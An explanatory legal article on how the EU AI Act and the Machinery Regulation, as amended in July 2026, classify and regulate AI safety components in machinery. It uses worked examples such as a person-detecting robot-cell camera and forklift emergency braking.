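# How the EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation govern AI safety components in machines

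## The two laws and what changed in July 2026

Two European Union laws govern artificial intelligence (AI) that protects people from machines. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines and the safety devices that go with them. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. Both bind companies directly in every member state, and the legislature wrote them to apply together. A third law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended both with effect from 27 July 2026. The AI Act now settles which AI in machinery counts as "high-risk". The Machinery Regulation is meant to set the requirements for that AI, but does not yet contain all of them.

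### A camera in a robot cell

A factory robot might work behind fencing that is open on one side so that a worker can load parts. The robot is strong and fast enough to kill. A camera covers the opening, and a neural network (a program that learned from example images instead of following rules a programmer wrote) detects whether a person is in the picture. When it detects someone, the control system brings the robot to a safe stop and holds it there until somebody restarts it.

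Many cells do this job with a light curtain, a row of infrared beams that stops the robot when somebody breaks it. An engineer can list most of the ways a light curtain fails, but nobody can do that for the network, which might miss a person because its training images lacked a certain posture, coat or kind of lighting. If it misses someone, the robot keeps running. False alarms don't hurt anyone directly, but enough of them will tempt the staff to switch the camera off.

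It will matter in law whether a specialist firm sells the camera as a separate product or the company that builds the cell builds it in. It will also matter whether the network stays fixed after training or keeps learning in the factory.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a similar case. A forklift uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, but the system does not recognise a person and the brake never engages. There is no record that would let the driver find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

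### How EU product law works

The EU regulates most industrial products in the same way. The law sets goals, engineers work out how to meet them, and the manufacturer must show that the product meets them before selling it. The product can then be sold throughout the EU, and no member state may block it on grounds the law already covers.

Lawyers call these goals essential requirements, and Annex III of the Machinery Regulation lists them for machines. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment and then deals with each hazard in a fixed order: remove it or minimise it by design, protect people against what remains, and warn users about any risk that is left. The builder of the robot cell would therefore first consider whether a slower or weaker robot could do the work. The camera belongs to the second step, and training and warning signs to the third. The requirements are mandatory, but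 where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. This exception could matter a good deal for AI safety components, because nobody can reduce their error rate to zero.

Such general requirements give an engineer little guidance on how many milliseconds a stop may take. Harmonised standards provide that detail. European standardisation organisations draft these technical documents at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has published a standard's reference, a product that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses another solution must describe it and show that it works. If the standardisation organisations do not deliver the requested standards,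 the Commission can under certain conditions write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements. The manufacturer always compiles technical documentation, including the risk assessment, drawings, test results and the standards used. Where sensor data control safety-related operations, as in the robot cell, the documentation must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data, development, testing and validation behind it. Some procedures also involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products and notified to the Commission. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees.

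The procedures come in modules, which EU law labels with letters. The Machinery Regulation uses five.

| Module | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Internal production control | The manufacturer does everything alone and declares conformity on its own responsibility. |
| B | EU type-examination | A notified body examines the technical documentation and a specimen, and issues a certificate valid for at most five years. |
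| C | Conformity to type | The manufacturer ensures that each unit matches the type certified under module B. |
| G | Unit verification | A notified body examines and tests the individual machine. |
| H | Full quality assurance | A notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing, and audits it periodically. |

Module C is used only after module B. The modules a manufacturer can use depend on Machinery Annex I, a two-part list of riskier products. For a product in Part A, the manufacturer can choose modules B and C together, module G, or module H, all of which involve a notified body. For a product in Part B, the manufacturer can also choose module A if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to that kind of product and cover all the relevant requirements. All products outside the list go through module A.

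The robot-cell camera could fall under both parts of the list. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", which describes the camera exactly. Part A includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, which may also describe it. If the Part A entry governs, the manufacturer can never assess the camera without an outside body, whatever standards are later adopted.

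According to a summary of the regulation by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, once the assessment has demonstrated compliance, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity and then affixes the CE marking. The marking is therefore the manufacturer's own statement that the machine meets EU law. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking, but the manufacturer remains legally responsible. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules after sale and can order a correction, withdrawal or recall. A member state can act even against a machine that meets every requirement if it turns out to be dangerous.

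### What each law is for, and how they connect

The Machinery Regulation protects the health and safety of people and, where appropriate, domestic animals, property and the environment. It covers hazards whether a blade or software causes them, whereas the AI Act regulates a particular technology. The AI Act's aims, as restated in the Digital Omnibus on AI, are a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Because these aims include fundamental rights, a camera that recognised people with dark skin less reliably than others would raise a question of discrimination under the AI Act, in addition to being a safety problem under the Machinery Regulation.

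The AI Act bans a few practices and applies most of its duties to high-risk AI systems. Those duties address risks the law treats as special to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and opacity. Article 6(1) sets out one way an AI system can be high-risk. Roughly, the system must be a safety component of a regulated product (a part that protects people or whose failure endangers them) or be such a product itself, and the law must require an outside conformity assessment of that product.

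"Regulated product" here means a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's list has two sections, and how much of the AI Act applies to a product depends on which section lists the law that covers it.

Under Section A, which includes medical devices, the high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product's own law. The manufacturer follows that law's conformity assessment procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment.

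Most of the AI Act does not apply to products under Section B, which includes civil aviation. Its requirements apply indirectly, when the EU writes them into the product's own rules. In aviation, for example, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts technical rules on AI safety components. Until the EU adds the requirements to a Section B product's rules, that product can contain high-risk AI without being subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

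### The change of July 2026

Machinery was originally the first entry in Section A of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI deleted that entry and added the Machinery Regulation to the end of Section B. Under the amended AI Act, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply" to high-risk AI in machinery.

Those provisions contain very little that a machine manufacturer must comply with. Article 6(1) is the classification test. The new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of such AI in real-world conditions. Articles 102 to 110 amend other EU laws, Article 111 contains transitional rules, and Article 112 requires the Commission to review the AI Act periodically. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing schemes, apply only to the extent that the Machinery Regulation has taken over the high-risk requirements.

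Under the original arrangement, the manufacturer of a high-risk camera would have had AI Act duties on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the new one, the AI Act still determines whether the camera is high-risk but does not impose those duties. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts by 2 August 2028. Delegated acts are binding rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member-state governments objects.

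The legislature made the change because the two laws might overlap and because machinery is a sector with its own characteristics. According to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), the package as a whole was meant to support companies while keeping the AI Act's main provisions.

AI in machinery is still regulated. The amendment left Machinery Annex I unchanged, so the entries on machine learning still require the involvement of a notified body. Machinery Annex III already requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the intended evolution of a self-evolving system, as far as they can foresee those hazards at the time of sale.

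Ståhl and Romani nonetheless see a two-year limbo for workers, since standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee. The AI-specific requirements are indeed missing for now, but moving machinery to Section B did not by itself cause the wait. The same amending law postponed the high-risk duties for every product in AI Act Annex I, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The camera's manufacturer would therefore have had no such duties before that date even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move affects what happens afterwards, because the duties for medical devices are already law and will apply from that date, whereas those for machinery depend on a text that the Commission has still to adopt.

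Late standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement. According to the timeline *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standardisation organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

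### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes both laws on the same day. |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament and Council sign the Machinery Regulation, which enters into force on 19 July. |
| 20 January 2024 | The Machinery Regulation's rules on notified bodies begin to apply, three years before the rest. |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August. |
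| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign the Digital Omnibus on AI, which enters into force on 27 July. |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies in full and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in Machinery Annex III to apply. The AI Act's classification test for AI in products applies from the same day. |

The first entry is based on the European Commission's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery products* (2021), the proposal that became the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI records Parliament's vote on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July, though some accounts, including Ståhl and Romani's and the research service's, date the 2026 amendment to May.

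The January 2027 date needs checking because it has already changed once and industry has tried to move part of it again. The Machinery Regulation was first published with the date 14 January 2027. A correction in the Official Journal of 4 July 2023 changed it to 20 January, but the old date still appears, for example in the Cyprus News Agency's October 2026 report *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*.

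In September 2025, several industry associations published a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*. They wanted the compulsory outside assessment of machine-learned safety functions to wait until at least 24 months after the Commission had finished its guidance on the subject. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the request, and the Digital Omnibus on AI did not include the postponement. The Omnibus amends Articles 8, 20 and 47 of the Machinery Regulation but not Article 54, so the application date remains 20 January 2027, including for machine-learned safety functions. In autumn 2026, the Swedish research institute RISE was still preparing companies for that date in its webinar *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*.

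However, machines and safety components already on the market under the old directive by that day may stay on sale, and a type-examination certificate that a notified body issued under the directive remains valid until it expires.

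## What counts as a safety component

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently, so a part can qualify under one law but not the other. Under the AI Act, being a safety component is one of the conditions that can make AI in a machine high-risk, and so subject to requirements that the Commission has yet to write. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is itself a regulated product, so its manufacturer must assess it, sign a declaration of conformity for it and affix the CE marking.

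### The two definitions

Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function" for the product or AI system it belongs to, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property. The camera in the robot cell meets both conditions, because its job is to protect people and a missed detection endangers them.

Article 3(3) of the Machinery Regulation requires both that the component have a safety function, by design or intention, and that its failure endanger people. It also adds two conditions. Someone must place the component on the market independently, not only as part of a finished machine, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary component in its place.

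This last condition separates protective devices from working parts. The motor in a robot's joint is not a safety component, even though its failure might injure someone, because the robot cannot move without it. A light curtain does qualify, because the robot would still run without it and could then injure someone. The wording about ordinary components covers parts like a safety relay. The machine needs a relay in that position, but an ordinary one would also make it run.

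The Machinery Regulation also defines "safety function", in Article 3(4), as a function that serves a protective measure, meaning a measure that eliminates a risk or, if that is impossible, reduces it. Failure of the function must also be liable to increase that risk. Whether a function qualifies therefore depends largely on how the designer has dealt with the machine's hazards. If the builder of the robot cell relies on the camera to keep people from being struck, stopping the robot is a safety function, even if the camera is marketed only for productivity.

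| Element | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of part | A component of a product or of an AI system | A physical or digital component, including software, of a product the regulation covers |
| Safety function | Sufficient alone | Necessary |
| Dangerous failure | Sufficient alone | Necessary |
| What is at risk | People or property | People |
| Separate sale | Irrelevant | Necessary |
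| Role in the machine | Irrelevant | The machine must be able to run without it, or with an ordinary part instead |

Two scope rules affect the row on separate sale. Supplying something free of charge in the course of business still counts as placing it on the market, so a safety program that a firm gives away can be a safety component. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to a safety component that the manufacturer of the original machine supplies as a spare part to replace an identical one.

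The AI Act's definition is broader than the Machinery Regulation's in most respects, but it only affects AI. A light curtain that works by simple electronics is a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, but the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply to it.

### What the July 2026 rewording changed

Article 3(14) of the AI Act ties a component's safety function to its intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The Digital Omnibus on AI added this clause. Before July 2026, the Act did not define "safety function", so a lawyer could much more easily have argued that a component fulfilled one whenever it in fact made the product safer.

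The legislature gave its reasons in recital 7 of the amending law. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not set rules themselves.) The legislature thought the old definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and that it might make more AI high-risk than the actual risks justified. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name.

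Under Recital 7, the provider determines the intended purpose. The recital lists purposes that do not amount to a safety function: user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience, and quality control unrelated to safety. An AI system also does not have a safety function merely because it operates inside a regulated product.

The recital excludes only systems whose provider intends them "solely" for the listed purposes. Without that word, some of the exclusions could cover nearly all AI in machines, since nearly all of it automates something. The robot-cell camera automates the job of a person standing by the stop button, but its purpose is also to prevent injuries.

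The amendment did not change the failure test, which is the alternative after the word "or" in the definition. The new clause explains only when a component fulfils a safety function. The exclusions in recital 7 are also part of that recital's explanation of safety functions. An AI system that optimises performance can therefore fail the function test and still be a safety component if its malfunction could hurt somebody. Recital 7 does not mention this, so a provider who read it without the article could easily conclude that an optimisation tool is always exempt.

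### The Commission's draft guidelines

The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, less than two weeks after negotiators provisionally agreed on the amendment. The consultation closed on 23 June (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

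The draft has limited legal weight in any case. Its general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. It also provides for further consultation before adoption with the AI Board, which represents the member states.

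The draft quotes the old wording of Article 3(14), as did the online version, the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, in July 2026. Its substance, however, is close to the new law. Its test for a safety function is almost the same as the clause that the legislature added. Its list of functions that do not qualify is close to recital 7's, though it omits "user assistance", which recital 7 excludes. The amendment did not change the words that the draft's account of the failure test concerns, so that account remains as useful as before.

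The European Commission treats the AI Act's definition of "safety component" as "autonomous", meaning that a manufacturer classifying an AI system under Article 6(1) must use the definition in Article 3(14) and ignore the one in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission's reason is that the term should mean the same thing in every sector, from toys to trains. This reading is hard to fault, since each law defines its terms for its own purposes. Moving machinery to Section B does not seem to affect this reading, because Article 6(1) still applies and depends on the term.

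The main evidence for the function test is what the provider has written in the instructions for use, technical documentation, and promotional or sales material. The Commission's examples of qualifying functions include detecting a dangerous situation, preventing a machine from starting up when it behaves abnormally, and triggering a safe stop. Supervising or controlling another system that performs a safety function also qualifies, so an AI system that never moves or stops anything can pass the test if its purpose is to check that a safety device is working.

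The failure test depends on consequences, and the provider has less control over its outcome. The evidence for this test is the system's architecture and an analysis of how the system can fail and with what effects. "Failure" has a broad meaning in the draft, which includes missed detections, false alarms, late outputs, loss of availability, and performance drift. The cause can also lie outside the system, for example in a kind of input data the developers had not foreseen.

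The Commission requires that a failure endanger people or property in the context of the actual product, so a merely theoretical possibility of failure is not enough. Endangerment means an increase in hazard, which can occur when an AI system puts a product into an unsafe state, leaves it in one, or prevents a protective response. The Commission does not count reputational damage, purely financial loss, minor deterioration of a service, or inconvenience as endangerment.

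The two tests can give different answers for the same AI system. Suppose an AI system in a household gas appliance adjusts combustion to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, the system meets the failure test and is a safety component. If the AI only learns when the household likes the heating on, a malfunction would mean a cold evening or a higher bill, so the system meets neither test.

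### Five systems under both definitions

The draft guidelines discuss the robot-cell camera, a crop sprayer and wear detection. The answers below for the forklift and the path planner are based on the draft's general criteria, so the final guidelines or a court ruling might differ.

| AI system | AI Act: function test | AI Act: failure test | Safety component under the Machinery Regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
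| Robot-cell camera | Passes | Passes | Only if sold separately |
| Targeting system of a crop sprayer | Fails | Passes, in the Commission's view | No |
| Emergency braking on a forklift | Passes if its purpose is to prevent collisions | Probably passes | Only if sold separately |
| Path planner backed by a safety scanner | Fails | Depends on what the scanner covers | No |
| Wear-prediction tool | Depends on its purpose | Depends on who relies on it | Possibly, if sold separately |

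In an example close to one the European Commission uses, a vision system detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or slows the robot. The system has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent injury. If the same camera only counted how often staff entered the cell, it would have no safety function, and its failure would not endanger anyone's health or safety.

Under the Machinery Regulation, whether the camera is a safety component depends on how it is supplied. If a specialist firm sells the camera separately, the camera meets all the conditions. If the builder of the cell develops it and supplies it only as part of the cell, it is not a safety component, although detecting people is still a safety function and the cell as a whole must still be safe. The builder may still need a notified body, because Annex I of the Machinery Regulation has a separate entry for machines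 with built-in safety systems that learn.

The difference could create ambiguity when the Commission writes the new AI requirements. Recital 42 of the Digital Omnibus on AI describes their subject partly as high-risk AI "used as a safety component in machinery". Presumably the AI Act's definition applies, since that Act determines what is high-risk. But the requirements will be in the Machinery Regulation, where the same term excludes a built-in camera. Unless the Commission makes clear which meaning it intends, a manufacturer could argue that the requirements cover only components sold separately.

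An AI system on a crop sprayer might choose which parts of a field to treat so that the farmer uses less chemical. This is optimisation, so the system does not meet the function test. But the Commission gives it as an example of a system that may meet the failure test, because it could endanger people nearby if it does not adequately account for their presence.

If the system mistakes a person for a patch of weeds, it has clearly malfunctioned. But if the developers never built it to look for people, it might spray somebody while working exactly as designed, and calling that a "failure or malfunctioning" stretches the words. Spraying a person is arguably an incorrect output whatever the developers intended, and the Commission lists incorrect outputs as failures. The Court of Justice might not accept this argument, though, and a sprayer manufacturer has an obvious interest in challenging it.

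The draft also gives the example of a drone or robot that uses AI to forecast yields or plan irrigation. The AI system normally meets neither test, but the Commission adds in a footnote that this changes if its failure could endanger someone in the context of the particular product.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the sprayer's targeting system is not a safety component, even if a firm sells it as an add-on, because it doesn't fulfil a protective measure.

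The forklift's emergency braking system in Ståhl and Romani's example easily passes the function test if its provider says its purpose is to prevent collisions. But the provider might instead market it as driver assistance, because recital 7 excludes systems that serve only to assist the user. An authority could answer that a system that brakes before a collision plainly does more than assist, and that the instructions and sales brochures probably describe it that way. Even one sentence about protecting pedestrians in a brochure could undo its classification as driver assistance.

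Under the failure test, a component can be a safety component even if its provider did not intend it for safety. The Commission's closest example is lane assistance in a vehicle, which a provider might intend only to improve the driving experience, but which might steer unexpectedly and cause a crash. A forklift that brakes hard for no reason could likewise throw its load or its driver.

The missed detection is a harder case. In Ståhl and Romani's story, the AI does not brake and the driver stops the truck just in time. The failure may have endangered the colleague, because drivers and pedestrians who trust automatic braking may take less care. A system that usually works but sometimes fails could therefore leave them in more danger than having none. A provider could argue that the colleague was no worse off than beside a forklift with no such system, but that ignores this change in behaviour.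 The Commission's criteria also favour treating the missed detection as endangerment, because they include leaving a product in an unsafe state.

If a firm sells the braking system as a retrofit kit, the system is also a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, because the truck can drive without it and braking for a pedestrian reduces a risk. If the system comes only as part of a new truck, it is not a safety component under that regulation.

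Many mobile robots have a learned planner that chooses the route and speed, and a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot when something enters a zone around it. The planner has no safety function because its purpose is to get the robot to its destination. The robot also cannot work without it, so the planner is not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation. The scanner is a safety component if somebody sells it separately, but the AI Act does not apply to it because it contains no AI.

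Whether the planner meets the AI Act's failure test depends on how well the scanner protects people from the planner's mistakes. If the planner steers towards a person and the scanner always stops the robot in time, the error only delays a delivery. This fits the Commission's view that the failure must endanger somebody in the context of the actual product. But the scanner may watch only one horizontal plane, a little above the floor, and miss a load that sticks out higher up. It may also assume a maximum speed, because a faster robot needs more room to stop. If only the planner keeps the robot below that speed, a planner error can leave the scanner unable to stop the robot in time, and the planner then looks like a safety component.

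An engineer can therefore influence the classification by design. A speed limit that works independently of the planner makes the robot safer and also gives the manufacturer a good argument that the AI is not a safety component. Using AI to switch between the scanner's protective zones has the opposite effect on classification, because the AI would then control a system that performs a safety function, and such control is on the Commission's list of safety functions.

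The Commission also lists AI that detects a need for maintenance whose neglect could hurt people or damage property. Its example is a system that checks for wear in safety-related parts or parts whose failure may cause harm. A wear-prediction tool that monitors the brake of a press to prevent injuries would pass the function test.

Many such tools are sold to reduce downtime. Under the new clause, the provider's purpose decides whether a tool has a safety function. A tool that the provider intends only to prevent production stops does not have one, even if it monitors a spindle that could break and throw fragments. The Commission's example alone could be read to mean that the danger from the part is decisive.

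Whether the tool meets the failure test then depends on how the factory uses it. A missed warning matters little if technicians still inspect the spindle every month, but it can leave a cracked spindle running if the factory has replaced those inspections with the tool. A provider that tells customers in its instructions that they can stop inspecting will struggle to deny this danger.

The AI Act protects property as well as people, so its failure test, read literally, might cover many tools that have nothing to do with injuries. A broken spindle, for example, can wreck an expensive machine. The Commission counts damage to property as harm and excludes purely financial loss, but it does not explain how to treat damage to the monitored machine itself. The Machinery Regulation avoids this problem because its definition requires a danger to people. A wear-prediction tool might meet that definition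 if a firm sells it separately and machine builders rely on it to reduce a risk of injury, but a tool that only advises maintenance staff is a borderline case.

### Does the new wording weaken protection?

The trade union federation industriAll Europe, which represents seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, objected to any narrowing of the definition while negotiations were still under way. On 6 May 2026, it wrote to Arba Kokalari, who was steering the amendment through the European Parliament. In *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), the federation warned that a narrower definition could amount to deregulating AI that directly affects workers' safety. It pointed out that workers still face risks from modern machines with advanced safety devices, and argued that automation adds new ones.

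The ETUC made a related point two days later, after the provisional agreement. Its statement appears in the Estonian Trade Union Confederation's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). If the definition shrinks, AI in products that workers use could reach the market without any of the high-risk safeguards. (There is a separate complaint that the classification rule in Article 6(1) misses risks peculiar to AI, because it borrows its risk categories from older product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, make that case.)

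The legislature states in recital 7 that the definition should cover only AI that could harm people's health and safety or property, and that the old wording risked covering more. On this view, AI systems outside the new definition never belonged in the high-risk category.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The unions mostly warned against "further" narrowing. Even in August, after the amendment had taken effect, Ståhl and Romani described AI-supported braking as at risk only if the definition is narrowed again. Reacting to the agreement, industriAll Europe said it had warned of a weakened definition and that the outcome confirmed many union concerns, but it did not identify a system that the new wording excludes.

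Such a system would have to make people safer in practice without its provider intending it to, and its failure would have to endanger no one. The last condition rules out most of the worrying examples, including the sprayer and probably the forklift, and leaves a fairly small group of systems. One might be a display that the provider sells as a convenience for crane operators, and that happens to show them when somebody is standing under the load. Under the old wording, an authority could have argued that the display performed a safety function. Now the authority would have to rely on the failure test.

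How much protection the new wording removes therefore depends on what "endangers" means when a protective system does nothing. A display that fails to show the person under the load endangers that person if the comparison is with the same machine and a working display. It usually does not if the comparison is with a machine that never had the display, unless the operator had come to rely on it. The Commission's phrase "an increase in hazard" fits either comparison, but its examples, which include missed detections and products that remain in an unsafe state, favour the comparison with a working system.

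If the final guidelines and the Court of Justice take that view, the rewording changes little for machinery. If the Court adopted the other comparison, providers could avoid classification for many assistive systems through their choice of words, much as the unions fear. But the intended purpose includes what a provider's sales material promises, so a firm that markets its system for safety could not easily tell the authorities that the system has no safety purpose.

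## What counts as self-evolving behaviour

The robot-cell camera could belong in either part of Machinery Annex I, depending on whether its behaviour counts as self-evolving. Point 5 of Part A lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...". Point 6 applies the same phrase to systems that are built into a machine and have not been sold separately. The European Parliament's summary of the law counts both among six categories with a higher risk factor. A product under either point always needs a notified body.

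"Self-evolving behaviour" has no binding legal definition. Article 3 of the Machinery Regulation defines 38 terms, but not this one, and the July 2026 amendment did not add a definition.

People who work with the regulation therefore read the term in two ways. On the wide reading, any safety function whose behaviour comes from machine learning is self-evolving, even if it doesn't change after training. On the narrow reading, the behaviour must be able to change after the product is sold. The choice matters a great deal because, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, the vast majority of AI systems stop learning before they are put to use.

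### Four ways to build the camera

A neural network's weights are a large set of numbers that determine its output for a given image. Training adjusts the weights. During inference, when the camera is at work, the network applies them without changing them. Manufacturers can combine training and inference in different ways, and the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" in Annex I fits some of these combinations better than others.

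The simplest camera uses a frozen network. The manufacturer trains and tests the network in its laboratory, then fixes the weights, and every unit keeps those weights until it is scrapped. The network still responds to images that were not in its training data, sometimes wrongly, but it always gives the same answer to the same image.

Another manufacturer might sell a camera with a frozen network, collect images of missed detections from its customers, retrain the network on its own premises and send out new weights twice a year. The camera's behaviour changes after sale, perhaps a lot, but the camera does not learn by itself. An engineer picks the new data and can test the new version before releasing it. The case is less clear if the manufacturer automates the whole process, so that software gathers the images, retrains the network and installs the result overnight. The learning still happens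 on a server, but that seems a weak reason not to count it as self-evolving behaviour.

A recalibrating camera records the empty cell as background when a technician installs it, and during the day it shifts its detection threshold as the light changes. The threshold stays within limits the manufacturer has set, and the model's weights do not change.

Finally, a camera could go on training in the factory. It might treat every alarm that staff cancel as a mistake and adjust its weights. After a month, two cameras from the same batch would no longer behave alike. Intertek mentions problems peculiar to such systems, including "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Staff who cancel alarms carelessly could also teach the camera to ignore people.

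### Adaptiveness in the AI Act

The AI Act calls learning in use "adaptiveness". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and recital 12 explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. The word "may" makes this property optional, so a system that never changes can still be an AI system if it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Launer and Karrasch (2026), two lawyers at the firm Osborne Clarke, also state in their slides *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that the AI Act applies whether or not a system can adapt.

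All four cameras are therefore AI systems under the AI Act. On the narrow reading, "self-evolving" means roughly what "adaptive" means in the AI Act, but the Machinery Regulation makes compulsory outside checks depend on this property, which the AI Act treats as optional. On the wide reading, it is closer to the AI Act's requirement that a system infer, which a frozen network meets.

| Camera | What changes after sale | Adaptive under the AI Act? | Self-evolving, narrow reading | Self-evolving, wide reading |
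|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Updated by the manufacturer | The weights, at each update | Probably not, unless the process runs by itself | Probably not, with the same exception | Yes |
| Recalibrating | A few settings, within limits | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Learning in use | The weights, continually | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for the updated and recalibrating cameras are inferences from the wording, because most commentators discuss only the frozen camera and the one that learns in use.

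### What the wording supports

The most natural argument for the narrow reading is grammatical. "Self-evolving" describes an ongoing process, and the behaviour of a frozen network has finished evolving. Intertek favours the wide reading, but it calls a frozen network's ability to handle unfamiliar patterns "a form of evolved behaviour", and "evolved" implies that the process is over.

If machine learning were enough, the term "self-evolving" would also be redundant. *Control systems in the new regulation*, a French technical reference from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats the use of machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties by which the regulation identifies the products concerned.

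The phrase also appears outside Annex I, in places that fit the narrow reading better. One is the duty in Machinery Annex III to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of the product's behaviour, since a frozen camera's behaviour does not evolve. The rules on control systems in the same annex refer to a machine's "learning phase", when it might alter its own settings, and recital 12 describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions.

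A defender of the wide reading can answer that "self-evolving" describes where behaviour comes from. UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d'IA* (2025), by a group of French standardisation experts, takes this approach. According to the guide, all AI programs are "self-generated" by an algorithm rather than written by a human, and AI in the Machinery Regulation means the inference engine of an already trained model. A frozen network is self-evolving in this sense, but the redundancy remains because nearly everything made by machine learning is self-generated.

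Article 15 of the AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market". If points 5 and 6 of the Machinery Regulation were meant to cover only such systems, similar wording would have made that clear. This argument has limited force, since the legislature adopted the AI Act a year after the Machinery Regulation.

Supporters of the narrow reading rely most on recital 55, under which the rules on compulsory outside assessment should not apply to software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a set of slides from the Austrian metal industry association Metalltechnische Industrie, cites the recital for its unqualified statement that fully trained AI does not fall under these points.

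The recital does not go that far. The word "and" joins its two conditions, and a frozen network clearly meets one of them, because it can no longer learn. Whether it meets the other is less clear, because nobody programmed it to detect people in the way an engineer programs a light curtain. The developers chose a task and some examples, and the training algorithm produced the rest. One could reply that the camera has only one automated function and that its makers built it for nothing else.

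*Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machinery manufacturers' association VDMA, turns the recital into a scale. At one end is software that can neither learn nor develop and that carries out specified functions. At the other is software that can do both and whose functions nobody has exhaustively defined. Many gradations are conceivable in between, and the frozen camera is one of them. This seems the most accurate account of recital 55, which settles less than either camp would like.

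#### A difference between language versions

The regulation's versions in all the EU's official languages are equally authentic. In English and German, the listed products have self-evolving behaviour "using" machine learning, which suggests that the behaviour must evolve through machine learning. The French text of Annex I, as UNM reproduces it, covers components whose behaviour is self-evolving "et qui utilisent" (and which use) machine learning. This looks like two separate conditions, and so supports the narrow reading. But the French text of recital 55 uses a participle, like the English.

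The difference affects whether Part A covers the recalibrating camera. Suppose the camera adjusts its threshold with a simple brightness formula that involves no learning, while a frozen network does the detecting. On a narrow reading of the English text, the camera is outside Part A because no single part of it both evolves and uses machine learning. On the French text, the camera as a whole arguably has partially self-evolving behaviour and uses machine learning, so it is inside.

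When language versions diverge, the Court of Justice looks at the law's purpose and general scheme, which here better support the wide reading.

### What the rule is for

In recital 54, the European Union says it listed these systems because of dangerous characteristics such as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", which it believes could make accidents much more likely and more serious. The frozen camera depends on the images used to train it. It is opaque because nobody can tell from its weights which people it will miss, and autonomous because it triggers the stop without human approval. It may or may not be connected to a network. None of these characteristics requires the system to change after it is sold.

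The recital explains why self-evolving systems are dangerous. Most of those reasons also apply to frozen networks, but it does not follow that frozen networks are self-evolving. A recital also cannot extend an article or annex beyond what its wording supports.

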